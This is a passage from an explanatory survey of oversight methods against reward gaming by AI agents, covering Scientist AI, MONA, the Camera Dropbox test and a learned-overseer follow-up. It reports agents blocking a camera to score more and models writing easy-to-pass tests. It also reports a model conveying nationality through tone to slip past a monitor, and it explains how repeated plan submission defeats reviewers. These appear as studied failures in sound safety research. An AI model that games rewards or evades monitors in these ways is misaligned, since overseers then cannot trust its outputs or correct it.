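*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reviewer that estimates probabilities instead of proving safety. This reviewer, called Scientist AI, would learn to explain data, not to achieve goals. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the system would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set.

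Bengio and colleagues address the worry that a capable reviewer might game its own objective. Their proposed reviewer, the Scientist AI, would have a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens after it makes a prediction. To keep its predictions from influencing events, developers could ask it what would happen in a world where it didn't exist. Bengio and colleagues also expect it to become more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution.

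The diamond problem still applies, because harm can be likely even when nobody is likely to observe it. The Scientist AI would have to estimate the probability of harm, rather than of observed harm, and its developers would have to check that it did. It is still a research plan, so nobody has measured how well it would review an agent's actions.

### Searching for the reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer that catches nearly all gaming can still give little protection if the planner can submit another plan after each rejection. Suppose a planner submits its plans in order of predicted reward, highest first, until one passes. Suppose also that the top 20 plans all game the reward, and that the reviewer has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each one. The chance that the reviewer approves one of them is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 100 gamed plans at the top, the chance is over 99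 percent.

If the program instead stopped after the first rejection and alerted a developer, the chance would stay at 5 percent. Real errors are rarely independent, so repeated attempts could matter less than in this example if the reviewer reliably caught one kind of trick. They could matter more if the planner learned from each rejection or searched directly for plans the reviewer would approve.

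Dalrymple and colleagues intend their specifications to reduce this pressure. Once an agent has completely satisfied a specification, it has nothing more to gain from it, whereas it may always be able to collect more of an open-ended reward. But a planner that maximises a reward among the approved plans still has a reason to find any gamed plan that the specification allows.

### Approval without outcomes

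Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address the same pressure by changing what the agent learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, including rewards from a trick that takes several steps to set up. Under MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), the agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

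An overseer approves an action based on how useful they expect it to be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps the overseer expects to help. The overseer doesn't have to detect gaming, because a first step towards it earns no extra approval if the overseer can't see its purpose.

In a test called Camera Dropbox, an agent has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes. Each box adds 1 point to the score and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera raises the score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

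Farquhar and colleagues also tested language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted which decision earned reward. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality flagged almost none of the summaries. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

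The monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide the information, because the same thing happened when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality. In general, though, training a language model against a monitor that reads its stated reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

The loan task also provides evidence against approving plans by their simulated results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The gaming returned, because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy. If an overseer approves whichever plan turns out best in an accurate world model, the agent has much the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. This prevents only gaming that depends on features the world model leaves out.

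Simulated outcomes may still help with other kinds of gaming. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to show human raters the simulated results of a language model's advice, so that the raters don't reward answers that merely please the user. That kind of gaming takes a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent it. A MONA agent can also gain by misleading its overseer about the current step.

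MONA also has a drawback, because an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think monitoring and correction are still adequate.

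### What recent tests have measured

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced MONA's ideal overseer with a learned one. The learned overseer's approval was the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of gaming.

| Training | Gamed the task | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
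| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original study. Heath trained the agent in the last row for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in that study. That agent usually did neither the task nor the trick, so the absence of gaming is weak evidence that the learned overseer would restrain a competent agent.

None of these studies measured how much gaming a reviewer catches per plan reviewed. ReQueST and MONA measured the behaviour of the trained agents, which depends on much more than the reviewer's accuracy. The closest figure comes from the earlier test, in which GPT-5.2 detected 63 percent of hacks. In that test, however, GPT-5.2 reviewed records of completed behaviour, which contain the real outcome rather than a prediction.

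Researchers could measure how well review catches gaming by showing people the same honest and gamed plans as predicted videos and as videos of what really happened. If reviewers caught more gaming in the real videos, the world model's errors would explain the difference. Gaming they missed in both would show the limits of the reviewers or the camera. Some of the gamed plans should come from a search for plans that reviewers approve, because a fixed set of examples could miss the mistakes that a planner would find.
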